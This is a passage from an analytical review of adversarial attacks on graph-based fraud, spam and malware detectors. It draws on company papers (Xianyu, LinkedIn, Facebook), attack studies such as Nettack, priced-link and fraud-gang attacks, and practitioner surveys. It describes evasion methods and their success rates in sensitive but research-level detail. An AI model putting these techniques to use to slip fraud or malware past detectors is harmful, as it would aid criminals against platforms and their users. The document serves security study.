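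In many attack papers the GNN makes the final decision, as it does for the loan applicant. LinkedIn instead feeds its GNN's embeddings and other data into separate models, which choose the jobs or ads to show. The friend recommender works similarly. An attacker could greatly change the embedding and still have little effect on the recommendation if the other data outweighed it. An attack may therefore reduce the accuracy of such a system less than it reduces the accuracy of a GNN tested alone.

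LinkedIn's design may also have its own weakness. Many members have few links, which gives the GNN little to average, so Borisyuk and colleagues add artificial ones. They connect each member in the bottom 30% by number of links to about 50 similar members from the top 10%, judging similarity partly by profile text. In principle, someone with a new fake account could copy the style of a well-connected recruiter's profile and get links to such people without anyone accepting an invitation. Nettack's budget counts changes to links and features separately, but here a change to the text could create dozens of links.

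LinkedIn's system for recommending people has a feature that might limit other kinds of tampering. It weights the link between two members by

$$w_{uv} = \frac{c_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}$$

where $c_{uv}$ is the number of connections they share and $d_u$ and $d_v$ are their total numbers of connections. A fake account that connects to thousands of strangers raises its own total, which reduces the weight of each link unless it also shares many connections with the people it has linked to. The formula probably has more to do with good recommendations than with security, but it would make some attacks more expensive.

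Attacks on links make even less sense for Google Maps, where the links represent connections between roads. A resident who wanted less traffic might try to make a street look congested by sending false location data. In the attack papers' terms, that would be an attack on the features, so most of the early research on changing links would be of little use to the resident.

### A company that planned for adversaries

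Of the companies with detailed papers, Alibaba was the clearest about adversaries. Li and colleagues named the amount of data and "adversarial actions" as the two main challenges for the Xianyu detector. The filter's performance declined as spammers kept rewording their comments to get past it.

The detector uses two graphs. In the first, the nodes are users and items for sale, and each comment is a link between the user who wrote it and the item it is about. A comment such as "check my profile photo for surprises" has no suspicious keywords, but the model can also use the other spam that the same user has posted. The second graph is meant to catch spammers who spread their comments over many accounts. Its nodes are comments, each linked to comments with similar content from other users about other items.

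Li and colleagues set the detectors so that at least 90% of the comments they flagged were spam, to avoid removing too many normal comments. At that setting, the company's existing model caught 54.9% of the spam. Adding the first graph raised this to 67.0%, and adding the second, which was designed for spammers who switch accounts, raised it to 71.0%. About a quarter of the gain came from the second graph, and most of the rest came from using links at all.

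The Xianyu case is direct evidence that adversaries influenced a commercial GNN. In the attack literature, the GNN is usually the weak point that needs protection, but Xianyu added its GNN as a defense because spammers had found ways around a model that relied more on the text. The spammers also mostly changed their wording, whereas Jin and colleagues assumed that an attacker would change the links and leave the features alone.

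Li and colleagues reviewed earlier work on spam detection and on GNNs, but not the research on attacking GNNs, although Nettack had been public for over a year. Attack researchers meant their work for company teams like this one, which worried about adversaries. This is only one example, but it suggests that attack researchers and company teams had little contact in 2019.

*Grad* similarly claims that its live results at WeChat Pay prove it is robust against fraudsters who disguise themselves. The results show that it separated fraud from normal activity better than the existing models did, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work once fraudsters had adapted to it.

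In other company papers, "robust" often has nothing to do with attackers. Ying and colleagues gave PinSage progressively harder training examples to improve its "robustness and convergence". Derrow-Pinion and colleagues wanted a "robust and production-ready" model because their model's quality varied too much during training, which would have given users inconsistent estimates. To reduce this variation, they adjusted the learning rate with meta-gradients, which Zügner and Günnemann had used to poison GNNs.

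The introductions to the papers on PinSage, AliGraph, Google Maps and LiGNN describe practical difficulties such as huge graphs, changing data and members who rarely visit the site, but none mentions people tampering with the graph.

### Who employed and funded the early researchers

Companies could also have contributed to attack research by employing the researchers or funding their work. The table lists employers or funders for five early papers, including *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020).

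| Paper | Employers or funders |
|---|---|
| Nettack, 2018 | Employer: Technical University of Munich. Funders: the German Research Foundation and the university's Institute for Advanced Study, with German and EU public money |
| Dai and colleagues, 2018 | Employers: Ant Financial, for four of the seven authors, and two other institutions |
| Wu and colleagues, 2019 | Employers: University of New South Wales, Australia's public research agency CSIRO, and China's National University of Defense Technology |
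| Pro-GNN, 2020 | Funder: US National Science Foundation, through seven grants |
| GNNGuard, 2020 | Employer: Harvard University |

Ant Financial is the only company in the table. The other entries are universities and public bodies. Zhang and Zitnik both gave email addresses at Harvard's medical school, which has no obvious connection to loan fraud.

Five papers are too few for a reliable percentage, and one more with company authors would double the number. A company could also have supplied computers or data, or hired a student for the summer, without being listed as an employer or funder. Still, if companies had been urgently trying to protect their GNNs, they would probably appear more often in the founding work.

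Companies contributed much more to building GNNs than to attacking them. AliGraph's eight authors all worked for Alibaba, and LiGNN's 23 authors all listed LinkedIn as their affiliation. Five of PinSage's six authors worked for Pinterest. Three of those five were also at Stanford, including Jure Leskovec, who was a professor there and Pinterest's chief scientist.

Such people could tell others at universities about commercial uses long before a paper appeared. They also helped make GNNs popular by showing that the models worked on billions of nodes. A student who took up GNNs because of PinSage might later have looked for a thesis topic and found that attacks were still a fairly open subject.

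### Why companies' silence is weak evidence

Most company papers don't mention tampering, but that is weak evidence that the companies weren't worried about it. Publishing a defence can weaken it, because attackers can then plan around it. A company that had found a serious weakness would have even more reason to keep it secret.

A rough calculation shows how little one should conclude from a single paper. Suppose that a company with a tampering problem would mention it in one paper out of five, and that a company without one would never mention it. These numbers are invented. If a reader initially thinks that the chance of a problem is 50%, and the company's paper doesn't mention one, the chance becomes

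$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

The paper does not mention a problem, which lowers the estimate by only six percentage points. If companies with a problem mentioned it half the time, the estimate would fall to 33%. The conclusion therefore depends on how often companies disclose their problems, and nobody has a good figure for that.

The GNN team may also have had nothing to report because another team had already dealt with the problem. A social network can delete fake accounts before it builds the graph, so the people who train the GNN might see few of them. Xianyu's system, for instance, removes spam and can disable the accounts that posted it, which helps any other model that uses the same data.

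In some industries, it is hard to find out whether a company uses GNNs at all. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026) reviews their use in chip design and calls the public evidence about GNNs "narrow and uneven". AlphaChip, which arranges the components of a chip, is one publicly reported case. Synopsys and Cadence sell design tools that use machine learning, but they don't disclose which types of model the tools use. Companies that keep this secret are unlikely to publish ways to fool their models.

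Not every system that uses a graph is a GNN. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a system that has searched transaction networks for signs of fraud for over two years and handles millions of accounts or other nodes a day. In one case, the patterns it found were ten times better than previous methods at uncovering hidden groups of fraudsters. The system produces features from the graph for other models, which doesn't require a GNN. Fraudsters have good reason to interfere with it, but attacks designed for GNNs wouldn't necessarily work on it.

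## Attacks on systems in use or close to it

Before anyone attacked a GNN, security researchers attacked a graph-based system that companies used. That work and later work on fraud and malware come closest to showing what criminals could do to a company's model. The strongest evidence would be a record of someone tampering with a working system for gain, followed by an experiment on a live system, and then an experiment on data from such a system. The weakest is a simulation in which researchers invented both the fraudsters and the attack.

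Criminals tamper with the data that graph-based systems rely on, but none of the papers below reports a criminal using a method like Nettack to calculate the best changes to make against a company's GNN. The tampering they report looks more like trial and error.

### Hiding infected computers in a telecoms network

Malware on an infected computer has to contact the criminals who control it. Some malware generates a long list of domain names every day and tries them until one works, so blocking a single address doesn't cut it off. The criminals register only a few of the names, so most of the look-ups fail. Pleiades, a commercially deployed detection system, uses these failures. It links each computer to the names it failed to find, groups names that the same computers looked up, and passes each group to a classifier that recognises malware families from how the names are spelled.

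In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) attacked their own simplified version of Pleiades rather than the commercial system. They used 12 days of real traffic from a large US telecoms company, averaging 262,000 computers and 1.8 million domain names that failed to resolve each day.

In the noise attack, the infected computers look up extra, harmless-looking names alongside the usual ones. Pleiades puts both in the same group, and the classifier no longer recognises the malware names by their spelling. It mislabelled one of 267 groups of malware names before the attack and all of them afterwards, even when the attacker had seen only the infected computers' traffic. The extra look-ups hardly made these computers more conspicuous, since 91% of them already had more failed look-ups than 95% of the computers on the network.

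In the other attack, the infected computers share fewer names, so their group becomes too weakly connected to distinguish from background noise. An attacker who chose at random how to do this succeeded about 75% of the time. Neither attack needed calculations like Nettack's.

The researchers also found remedies that were fairly easy to apply. Training the classifier on noisy groups reduced the share of wrong labels from 100% to about 7%, though false alarms for one malware family rose from 0.3% to 1.6%. Keeping more of the fine detail in the table of look-ups cut the hiding attack's success rate to about 25%. The retraining only protects against noise the defender has already seen, so the criminals could try a different kind.

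Yizheng Chen and colleagues removed computers from the defender's data to imitate a smaller network. With only 10% of the computers left, the hiding attack mostly failed, because a small network is easier to represent accurately and has fewer places to hide. The result implies that large telecoms companies are more exposed to the attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (2020) cited this work as evidence that attackers fail when they have seen only a small part of the network, but the experiment seems to have measured the effect of the network's size, which has little to do with how much the attacker knows.

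The same traffic contained real attempts at evasion. The malware family Pykspa looked up two sets of generated names as well as a list of harmless ones, which resembles the noise attack. Another family, Qakbot, generated useless extra names when it detected that it was running in an analyst's test environment. Yizheng Chen and colleagues thought that Pykspa's extra names might help it notice analysts or make its domains harder for defenders to take over, so the names may not have been meant to fool a graph model. The researchers described these attempts at evasion as in their infancy, and their version of Pleiades still found Pykspa.

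Some new malware families got past the classifier for a while by changing the form of their names. After 12 days the researchers retrained it on families found in the traffic, and it then recognised new variants of one of them. Xianyu's spammers had similarly reworded their comments. In both cases the criminals changed the content a filter examined, which they could do without knowing anything about the graph.

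### Putting a price on each link

Social networks and security companies also used graph-based systems to find fake accounts and malware. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, studied a family of methods called collective classification. These methods give every account a reputation score and spread the scores along the links. In the version that Wang and Gong attacked, the score of account $v$ is

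$$p_v = q_v + w \sum_{u \in N(v)} p_u$$

Here $q_v$ is a starting score. In their tests it was 0.5 for accounts known to be fraudulent, −0.5 for accounts known to be normal and 0 for the rest, and the weight $w$ was 0.01 for every link. The method recalculates all the scores until they settle, and treats accounts with a score below zero as normal.

Suppose a new fake account has links to three known fraudulent accounts. After one round its score is 0.01 × 1.5, or 0.015, so the system flags it. If it also gets links to four known normal accounts, its score becomes 0.01 × (1.5 − 2.0), or −0.005, and it passes. This case is much like that of the loan applicant with the respectable contacts, although this model has no trained weights and isn't a GNN.

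Links differ in how hard they are to get. A fraudster can easily link two of their own fake accounts, but needs to hijack a normal user's account or persuade its owner to accept a link from one of the fakes. Wang and Gong therefore gave each possible change a cost, $c_{uv}$, and looked for the cheapest set of changes that gets every target account past the detector:

$$\min_{\hat{A}} \; \sum_{u<v} c_{uv} \, |A_{uv} - \hat{A}_{uv}| \quad \text{where } p_v < 0 \text{ for every target } v$$

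They also limited the number of changes per account. If every cost is 1, the sum equals Nettack's count of changed links. They found an approximate solution by allowing fractional links and then rounding them.

Their largest test used a Twitter graph with 21 million users and 265 million links. They treated 145,183 suspended accounts as fraudulent and about 2.6 million active accounts as normal. The attacker had 100 target accounts, chosen at random from the fraudulent ones, and could change up to 20 links for each. The "simple rule" in the table deletes links to other fraudulent accounts, then uses any remaining changes to add links to random normal ones.

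| Attack | Target accounts that passed as normal |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random changes | 2% |
| Simple rule | 40% |
| Calculated, all links cost the same | 85% |
| Calculated, links to strangers cost more | 82% |

In the last row, a change between two of the attacker's own accounts cost 1, one with a hijacked account cost 10, and one with a stranger's account cost 100. The average change cost about 14, so at most about 13% of changes involved strangers. The attacker could mostly avoid changes involving strangers by using 100 hijacked accounts, which a real fraudster would first have to steal.

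The Twitter test used real fraudsters, but only those that Twitter had already caught. More skilful ones would still have been active, and the researchers would have counted them as normal. The other three graphs, from Facebook, Enron's emails and the review site Epinions, contained no known fraudsters. The researchers simulated them by copying the normal users and their links, labelling the copies fraudulent, and joining the two halves with 10,000 random links.

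The two security papers describe a different sort of attacker from Nettack's.

| | Nettack | Domain clustering, 2017 | Graph-based classification, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | The target or a few of its neighbours | Infected computers | Fake accounts and some hijacked ones |
| Attacker sees | The whole graph, all features and the training labels | At least the look-ups of the infected computers | At least the fake accounts and part of the network |
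| Aim | Any wrong label for one node | Hide a group of domain names | Get many accounts past a detector |
| Limit | Number of changes, plus statistical tests | Standing out, or losing control of the malware | Total cost of the links |

The criminals in the security papers own the items they want to hide, and they have to pay for what they change. They also need less data. In the Epinions test, attackers who had seen a fifth of the normal users did nearly as well as those who had seen everyone. But even the least informed attacker in the 2017 paper was assumed to know exactly how the detector worked, because researchers often publish such methods. This is a strong assumption if a company has changed the published method or keeps its settings secret.

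Wang and Gong also compared their attack with Nettack on the Facebook graph, which has 4,039 real users. Against a GCN, Nettack got 64% of the fraudulent accounts through and their attack got 54% through. Against the reputation method, Nettack got 22% through and their attack got 94% through. Their attack took 10 seconds, while Nettack took nine hours and was too slow to run on their three larger graphs.

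Wang and Gong wrote that companies were already using collective classification against malware and fraudulent users, and that it worked better than GNNs for some security problems, but that attacks on it were largely unexplored. In 2018 and 2019, researchers mostly attacked GNNs, which were newer and attracted more interest at machine-learning conferences. If their main concern had been the security of the graph-based systems that companies were using, they would probably have written many more papers on attacking collective classification.

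Their attack still changed existing accounts' links. In *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*, Xu, Du and Zeng (2020) had the attacker add fake nodes and choose links only for those nodes. In the best cases, all of the new nodes and all of the target nodes evaded the detector. This is closer to what someone can do by opening a batch of accounts, though the new accounts still need to get their links from somewhere.

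Facebook had found a way to use this difficulty against fraudsters. In *Friend or Faux*, Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), the last two of whom worked for the company, described SybilEdge, an algorithm that identifies fake accounts soon after they open. SybilEdge uses data on whom a new user sends friend requests to and how those people respond. A fraudster can choose the recipients but can't make them accept. In the loan example, the applicant's failed attempts to befriend respectable people would also count as evidence.

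SybilEdge scored an AUC above 0.9 on data from Facebook's network for new users who had sent only a few friend requests. Breuer and colleagues also reported that it coped with several ways fake accounts might choose their targets. This shows that the company was thinking about how fraudsters would adapt, particularly in their choice of links. However, SybilEdge isn't a GNN, and a list of plausible strategies is an easier test than an attack designed to defeat the algorithm.

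### Fraudsters in disguise

Fraudsters on review sites were disguising themselves long before anyone used GNNs to detect them. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how fraudsters add special characters to their text so that spam filters misread it, and form links with legitimate users or items.

Dou and colleagues' detector, CARE-GNN, selects which neighbours to include before it combines them. It outperformed the existing methods they compared it with on two real fraud datasets. They thought it impractical to design a detector for each exact disguise because real fraudsters change their methods so quickly. They designed for fraudsters' general habits, whereas someone defending against Nettack would calculate a worst case.

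Dou and Philip Yu, who worked on CARE-GNN, also co-wrote the survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, so the work on fraud and the work on attacks had at least two people in common. This overlap supports the industrial explanation better than the survey's introduction does, where the only relevant example is the hypothetical loan applicant.

But attacks on such detectors came late. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (December 2024), Choi, Kim and Whang wrote that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first study of how vulnerable GNN-based fraud detectors are. They meant GNNs built specially for fraud, which earlier work on node injection had passed over in favour of ordinary GNNs. The claim is true only in that narrow sense. In 2018, Dai and colleagues had attacked a GCN that looked for abnormal transactions, and Wang and Gong had also tested a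 GCN on fraudulent accounts. Even so, by the time of Choi and colleagues' study, researchers had used fraud to justify attacks on GNNs for six years, and CARE-GNN had been public for four.

Choi and colleagues simulated gangs that try to make a set of their fraudulent items pass as legitimate by adding new items around them. An insurance gang might add fake claims, and a gang on a review site might add fake reviews. The researchers' attack, MonTi, chooses the features and links of all the new items at once. Earlier methods added one item at a time and gave each the same number of links, so they could miss choices that only work in combination.

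One of their three datasets came from an unnamed insurance company. It had 122,792 claims, of which 1,264 were fraudulent, and experts had decided which claims to link. The other two contained reviews and news articles. The table shows the percentage of the gangs' items that each detector missed before and after the attack. For CARE-GNN and two similar detectors, the attacker used an ordinary GCN to plan the attack.

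| Detector | Insurance claims | Reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 28 → 99 | 87 → 92 | 47 → 93 |
| CARE-GNN | 16 → 19 | 30 → 56 | 48 → 88 |
| PC-GNN | 16 → 20 | 59 → 94 | 56 → 89 |
| GAGA | 16 → 27 | 28 → 30 | 22 → 41 |

On the insurance data, the attack ruined the ordinary GCN but raised the special detectors' miss rates by only 2 to 12 percentage points. The budget for new items, relative to the gang's surroundings, was four times as large as in the other two tests. When the attacker planned the attack on the same type of detector that the insurer used, the special detectors' miss rates were 21% to 35%. An insurer with a suitable detector would be in much less danger than the GCN results suggest.

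The detectors also missed a large share of fraud without any attack. CARE-GNN missed almost half of the fraudulent news articles before the attack began. A gang whose fraud already goes undetected half the time might see little reason to compute an attack.

The attack worked particularly well for large gangs. When there were at most ten items in and around the gang, it raised the share of fraudulent news articles that CARE-GNN missed from 48% to 59%. When there were more than 1,000, the share rose from 55% to 99%. Some of this difference probably comes from the attack's budget, which grew with the gang's surroundings up to a limit.

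The attacker in these tests knows far more than a real gang would. They can see the whole graph and some of the labels, and can give a new item almost any features and links. An insurance customer can't see other people's claims or how the insurer has linked them. Each fake claim might also need a policy, a diagnosis and a cooperative doctor. Choi and colleagues simulated their attack on real claims data from a company. They limited the number of fake claims, but didn't estimate what the claims would cost or check whether a person could file them.

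### Malware that has to keep working

Malware researchers have faced a similar restriction from the start, because a modified program still has to run. Many detectors for Android phones turn an app into a function call graph, where the nodes are pieces of code called functions and a link means that one function calls another. *MASKDROID* (2024), which proposes a detector that is harder to fool, gives the example of a real app with a function that reads the phone's Wi-Fi address. The detector classifies the whole graph, so each app gets one label, "malicious" or "harmless".

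If Nettack could attack such a graph, it might delete the most suspicious call. But the malware may need that call. Software that steals contacts has to read them and send them somewhere, and those are probably the calls that give it away. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) calls this the inverse mapping problem: the attacker has to find working malware that corresponds to the changed graph. In the notation of the general attack problem, the attacker no longer chooses from all the graphs within the budget, $\Phi(G)$, but from the smaller set

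$$\Phi_{\text{works}}(G) = \{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G) : \text{some program has the graph } \hat{G} \text{ and still does its job}\}$$

A made-up example shows how practical limits reduce an attacker's choices. Suppose a malicious app has 60 functions of its own, uses 40 that belong to the phone's operating system, and contains 300 calls, all made by its own functions. An attacker who could add or remove a call between any two different functions would have 100 × 99, or 9,900, possible single changes. But the malware's author can't rewrite the operating system, so calls made by the 40 system functions can't be changed, which leaves 5,940. If the app needs all of its existing calls, only 5,640 possible additions remain, and many of these would crash the app or change what it does.

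Many possible changes remain, but the attacker can no longer delete anything, and deletions may be the most useful changes. Programmers can recover some deletions by reorganising the code to do the same job with different calls. This takes several coordinated changes, and each may add something else that the detector could detect.

Researchers still fooled these detectors despite the restriction. *Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection* (2021) tested an attack on more than 30,000 Android apps. The attack succeeded in over 90% of cases when the researchers changed only the graphs. On the harder task of producing changed apps, its best success rate was 100%. Combining several types of change worked better than using one. The apps were real, but the detectors came from published research, and an app store or antivirus company may also run other checks.

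Attacking a detector is harder when the attacker knows less about it. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) proposed an attack for this situation and still called evading call-graph detectors "an open issue", two years after the structural attack. The first challenge it listed was keeping the malware working.

Tencent took part in some of the early malware work. In *αCyber* (2019), Hou, Fan and colleagues used samples from Tencent Security Lab to study attacks on Android malware detectors and a defence against them. Five of the nine authors worked at the lab, and the others were at Case Western Reserve University. The detectors can place many apps in one graph with several types of node, so an attacker can influence the verdict on one app by adding others.

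In *αCyber*, Hou and colleagues explained that the success of two earlier detectors might encourage criminals to attack them. This was only an expectation, and the paper's introduction states it more cautiously than many others do. But a security lab sees malware every day, so its staff could expect from their own work that somebody would try to get around a new detector. *αCyber* and the work of Dai and colleagues at Ant Financial are among the clearest signs that people in companies helped to start research on attacks against graph models.

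### Calculated attacks and trial and error

The next table grades the main cases by their closest contact with a working system.

| Case | Model | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers on Xianyu | Filter that relied more on text, before the GNN | Tampering in the wild |
| Pykspa and Qakbot | Domain clustering | Tampering in the wild, purpose unclear |
| Disguised fraudsters, 2020 | GNN-based fraud detector | Fraudsters' behaviour in stored data |
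| Noise and hiding attacks, 2017 | Copy of a commercial domain-clustering system | Data from a live network |
| Attack with priced links, 2019 | Reputation scores | Data from Twitter; simulation on three other graphs |
| *αCyber*, 2019 | Graph-based malware detector | Samples from a company's security lab |
| Structural attack on Android detectors, 2021 | Published call-graph detectors | Real apps |
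| Fraud gangs, 2024 | GNN-based fraud detectors | Real insurance claims with invented gangs |

None of these researchers attacked a live system. An experiment on a bank's fraud detector, for example, could let real fraud through and might be illegal without the bank's permission. But because they ran no live tests, they did not measure how a calculated attack fares against a company's other defenses, such as staff who review suspicious cases.

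The real-world attackers are not known to have calculated their changes either. The malware authors added names or changed the form of names, and the spammers reworded their comments. Anyone can find such tricks by trial and error.

None of the papers confirms an incident in which an attacker computed an optimised attack on a deployed GNN. They weren't written to collect incidents, so they may omit some. A company could also suffer such an attack without recognising it. It would see some odd links but couldn't easily tell whether the fraudster had chosen them with a surrogate model or by guesswork. Investigators would probably need the fraudster's software or a confession to be sure.

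A fraudster may also have little reason to use the calculated attack. In the Twitter test, 40% of the fake accounts passed with the simple rule and 85% with the calculated attack, so getting 100 working accounts would take about 250 with the rule and 118 with the attack. If new accounts are cheap, opening another 132 is easier than collecting part of Twitter's graph and hiring someone who can train a surrogate model. The fraudster can also see which accounts survived and copy them in the next batch.

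Planning an attack in advance helps much more when the attacker can't keep trying. Someone filing a large false insurance claim may get only one chance, and a failed attempt could lead to prosecution. Such a person would also find it hardest to get the data needed for planning. The insurer's graph is private, and testing an attack planned on a surrogate model means filing a claim.

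## What practitioners say about attacks on their models

Researchers have asked the people who build and protect companies' models about attacks. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and 271 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). In the most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals.

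All four studies are about machine learning in general, and none reports asking about GNNs in particular.

| Study | Who answered | Most feared attack | Attacks they had met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | Developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of them large | Poisoning, chosen by 10 organisations | No count given |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 people, found through personal contacts, online communities and social media | Poisoning | 24 people reported an incident, and 5 described an attack on machine learning |
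| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 people, found in much the same way | No ranking given | No count given |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 12 people, found through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni site | Poisoning, chosen by 5 of the 8 who had used neural networks | 5 people had met a security problem, not necessarily an attack |

These aren't random samples. People who care about security are probably more likely to answer such questions, and most of the organisations were in Europe or North America.

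### Poisoning was the main fear, but not a pressing one

Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, and only two chose adversarial examples, which are the inputs used in evasion attacks. (The published figures add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice.)

Zügner and colleagues also considered poisoning the realistic attack on node classification. But the interviewees may have had in mind cruder attacks that don't need a surrogate model. One financial company mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and was posting abuse within a day because users had sent it abuse.

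Few of the organisations were doing much about such attacks. One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance.

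These interviews were published in February 2020, when Jintang Li's list already had 59 papers from 2017 to 2019. Researchers had done a fair amount of work on attacking graph models before most of these organisations knew much about attacks on any model. This is evidence against the idea that companies in general were asking for the research, but it is weaker evidence about companies like Alibaba or Ant Financial, which had GNNs and had to deal with fraudsters. The 28 organisations included two banks and one social media analytics company.

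In 2022 Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what their most pressing security problems were before naming any attacks. They counted 35 mentions of ordinary security problems, such as access control, and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Half the respondents thought their risk of an attack in the next year was low or very low, and 17% thought it was high or very high.

The 40 respondents who had taken a course on attacks against machine learning considered such attacks more relevant than the other 99 did, but they were not significantly more likely to have experienced an incident. The course may have helped them see a real danger, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to take one. Some of the industrial concern that researchers cite as a reason for their work may also come from hearing about the research.

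### What the incidents looked like

Of the 24 people who reported an incident in the 2022 survey, nine gave no usable description, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The remaining five, or 3.6% of all respondents, described attacks on machine learning.

Even some of those five are doubtful. Two concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. A third respondent mentioned models "being retrained to provide false outputs" but gave no details. The clearest cases were job seekers who spammed a system to improve their chances, and workers at a partner company who stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they felt threatened by automation.

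The labellers were insiders, whereas the attacker in papers on graph attacks is usually an outsider. They changed only the labels, a kind of attack that Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues covered with their certificates in 2025. Another respondent had seen users try different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then share the results. The spammers on Xianyu did something similar.

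The true rate of attacks could be higher than 3.6%, because people can't report attacks they haven't noticed. Up to 35 of the 139 respondents were academics without industry experience. If they reported none of the five attacks, the rate among the others would be 4.8%.

Public records can't settle the matter either, because an attack on a bank's GNN could easily be missing from them. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that there were still no practical standards for reporting AI security incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) found the same gap for AI agents, and a large share of the incidents it counted involved agents or language models.

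### How much an outsider can see and change

In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their projects. The table shows the share who reported each kind of access. Between a tenth and a fifth of respondents skipped each question, so the true shares may be slightly higher.

| What outsiders could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Get the training data | 6.6% |
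| Get the model itself | 7.7% |
| Send queries | 39.5% |
| See the model's outputs | 49.1% |
| Get the model and send inputs, as white-box evasion requires | 4.1% |

At most about one project in 15 would therefore be open to an outsider who knew as much as Nettack's attacker. Attackers who can only send queries have more opportunities, but the number of queries they can send matters. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, another 16% set no limit, and only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by eight of the 11 query-based attacks that Grosse and colleagues looked at.

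They also compared poisoning papers with practice. All 16 papers in their comparison changed at least a tenth of the training data, while 30% of respondents took no training data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. By this measure the graph papers were modest. Nettack's eight changes for a typical paper in Cora-ML equal 0.1% of the graph's links, and Metattack usually changed 5%. (The two kinds of percentage aren't strictly comparable, since one counts links and the other counts training examples.)

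Papers on graph attacks let the attacker change many links that a real attacker could not. For example, Metattack can connect any two nodes, but a fraudster can't make two strangers befriend each other.

Limiting attackers to a small budget of changes may be too strict. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers don't have to keep their changes imperceptible. A fraud ring that expects to lose most of its accounts might open thousands of them without trying to preserve the graph's distribution of links.

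### What carries over to GNNs

The questionnaires gave respondents little opportunity to mention graphs. The 2022 options for the data people worked with included images, text, network traffic and social media data, but not graphs. Kakkad and colleagues listed five types of neural network, none of them GNNs. Only about 13 of the 271 people in the 2023 survey worked in finance or insurance, so even a question about GNNs would have produced few answers about fraud detection.

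Some of what practitioners say about machine learning in general probably applies to GNNs too. A bank has no more reason to publish a GNN than any other model, and a security team busy with phishing won't have more time to defend one. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, also found that practitioners thought about the security of whole workflows, while most academics studied single models. Whole workflows matter for a GNN like LinkedIn's, which supplies data to other models, because an attack on it could affect those models too.

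Practitioners' answers about data access are less reliable for graphs. In 2022, 14 people dismissed poisoning because outsiders couldn't get at the training data, the most common reason given. Eleven dismissed evasion because an attacker couldn't get at the data the trained model would be applied to. Lack of access is a good reason when a model is trained on X-rays from a hospital's own archive, but a bank's customers add to its payment graph whenever they pay someone, without seeing the rest of it. Even if thousands of them change the graph every hour, an employee could truthfully answer that no outsider has access to the training data.

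General surveys are therefore a fair guide to how little an attacker knows about a company's GNN, but they probably understate how easily the attacker can alter the company's data. They point to an attacker who can add links and accounts but sees almost none of the graph, and few early papers studied that kind of attacker.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In July 2022, Kathrin Grosse opened a research seminar on machine-learning security with a talk about her survey of practitioners. The seminar led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Its six authors, from two universities and the companies Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, argued that abundant evidence shows attackers using simple tactics against systems that include machine learning, while researchers mostly study powerful algorithms. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks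 Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify a single real attacker who had computed gradients.

The incidents in the surveys fit this argument, as do the spammers and malware authors who worked by trial and error. However, the evidence is a few years old. Attackers can now have AI write the code for a surrogate model, so calculated attacks may become more common.

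An attacker can also search for a good change without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to pick promising changes, then tests them and keeps the best. It suggests that a real attacker could pick changes at random instead, then test them in the same way. This search would be less efficient, but the model would still have the same weakness.

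Persistence can make up for a lot of inefficiency. In Wang and Gong's Twitter test, 2% of fraudulent accounts passed after random changes. If every new account had an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 would pass is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

In the 2023 survey, about 29% of respondents let outsiders send at least 100 queries.

The main argument for worst-case tests doesn't depend on what attackers usually do. Let $\Phi_{\text{real}}$ be all the changed graphs that real attackers could produce and $\Phi_{\text{test}}$ all those that a test permits. If the test permits everything that real attackers could do, then

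$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi_{\text{real}}} L(\hat{G}) \;\le\; \max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi_{\text{test}}} L(\hat{G})$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the attacker's targets. A model that does well in the worst permitted case is then safe from every real attacker, however they choose their changes.

This is a good argument, but its condition often fails because the budgets are small. The lender in the earlier example was provably safe from an applicant who changed one link, but an applicant who added two got the loan. A test with a budget of one would have reassured the lender without covering the second applicant.

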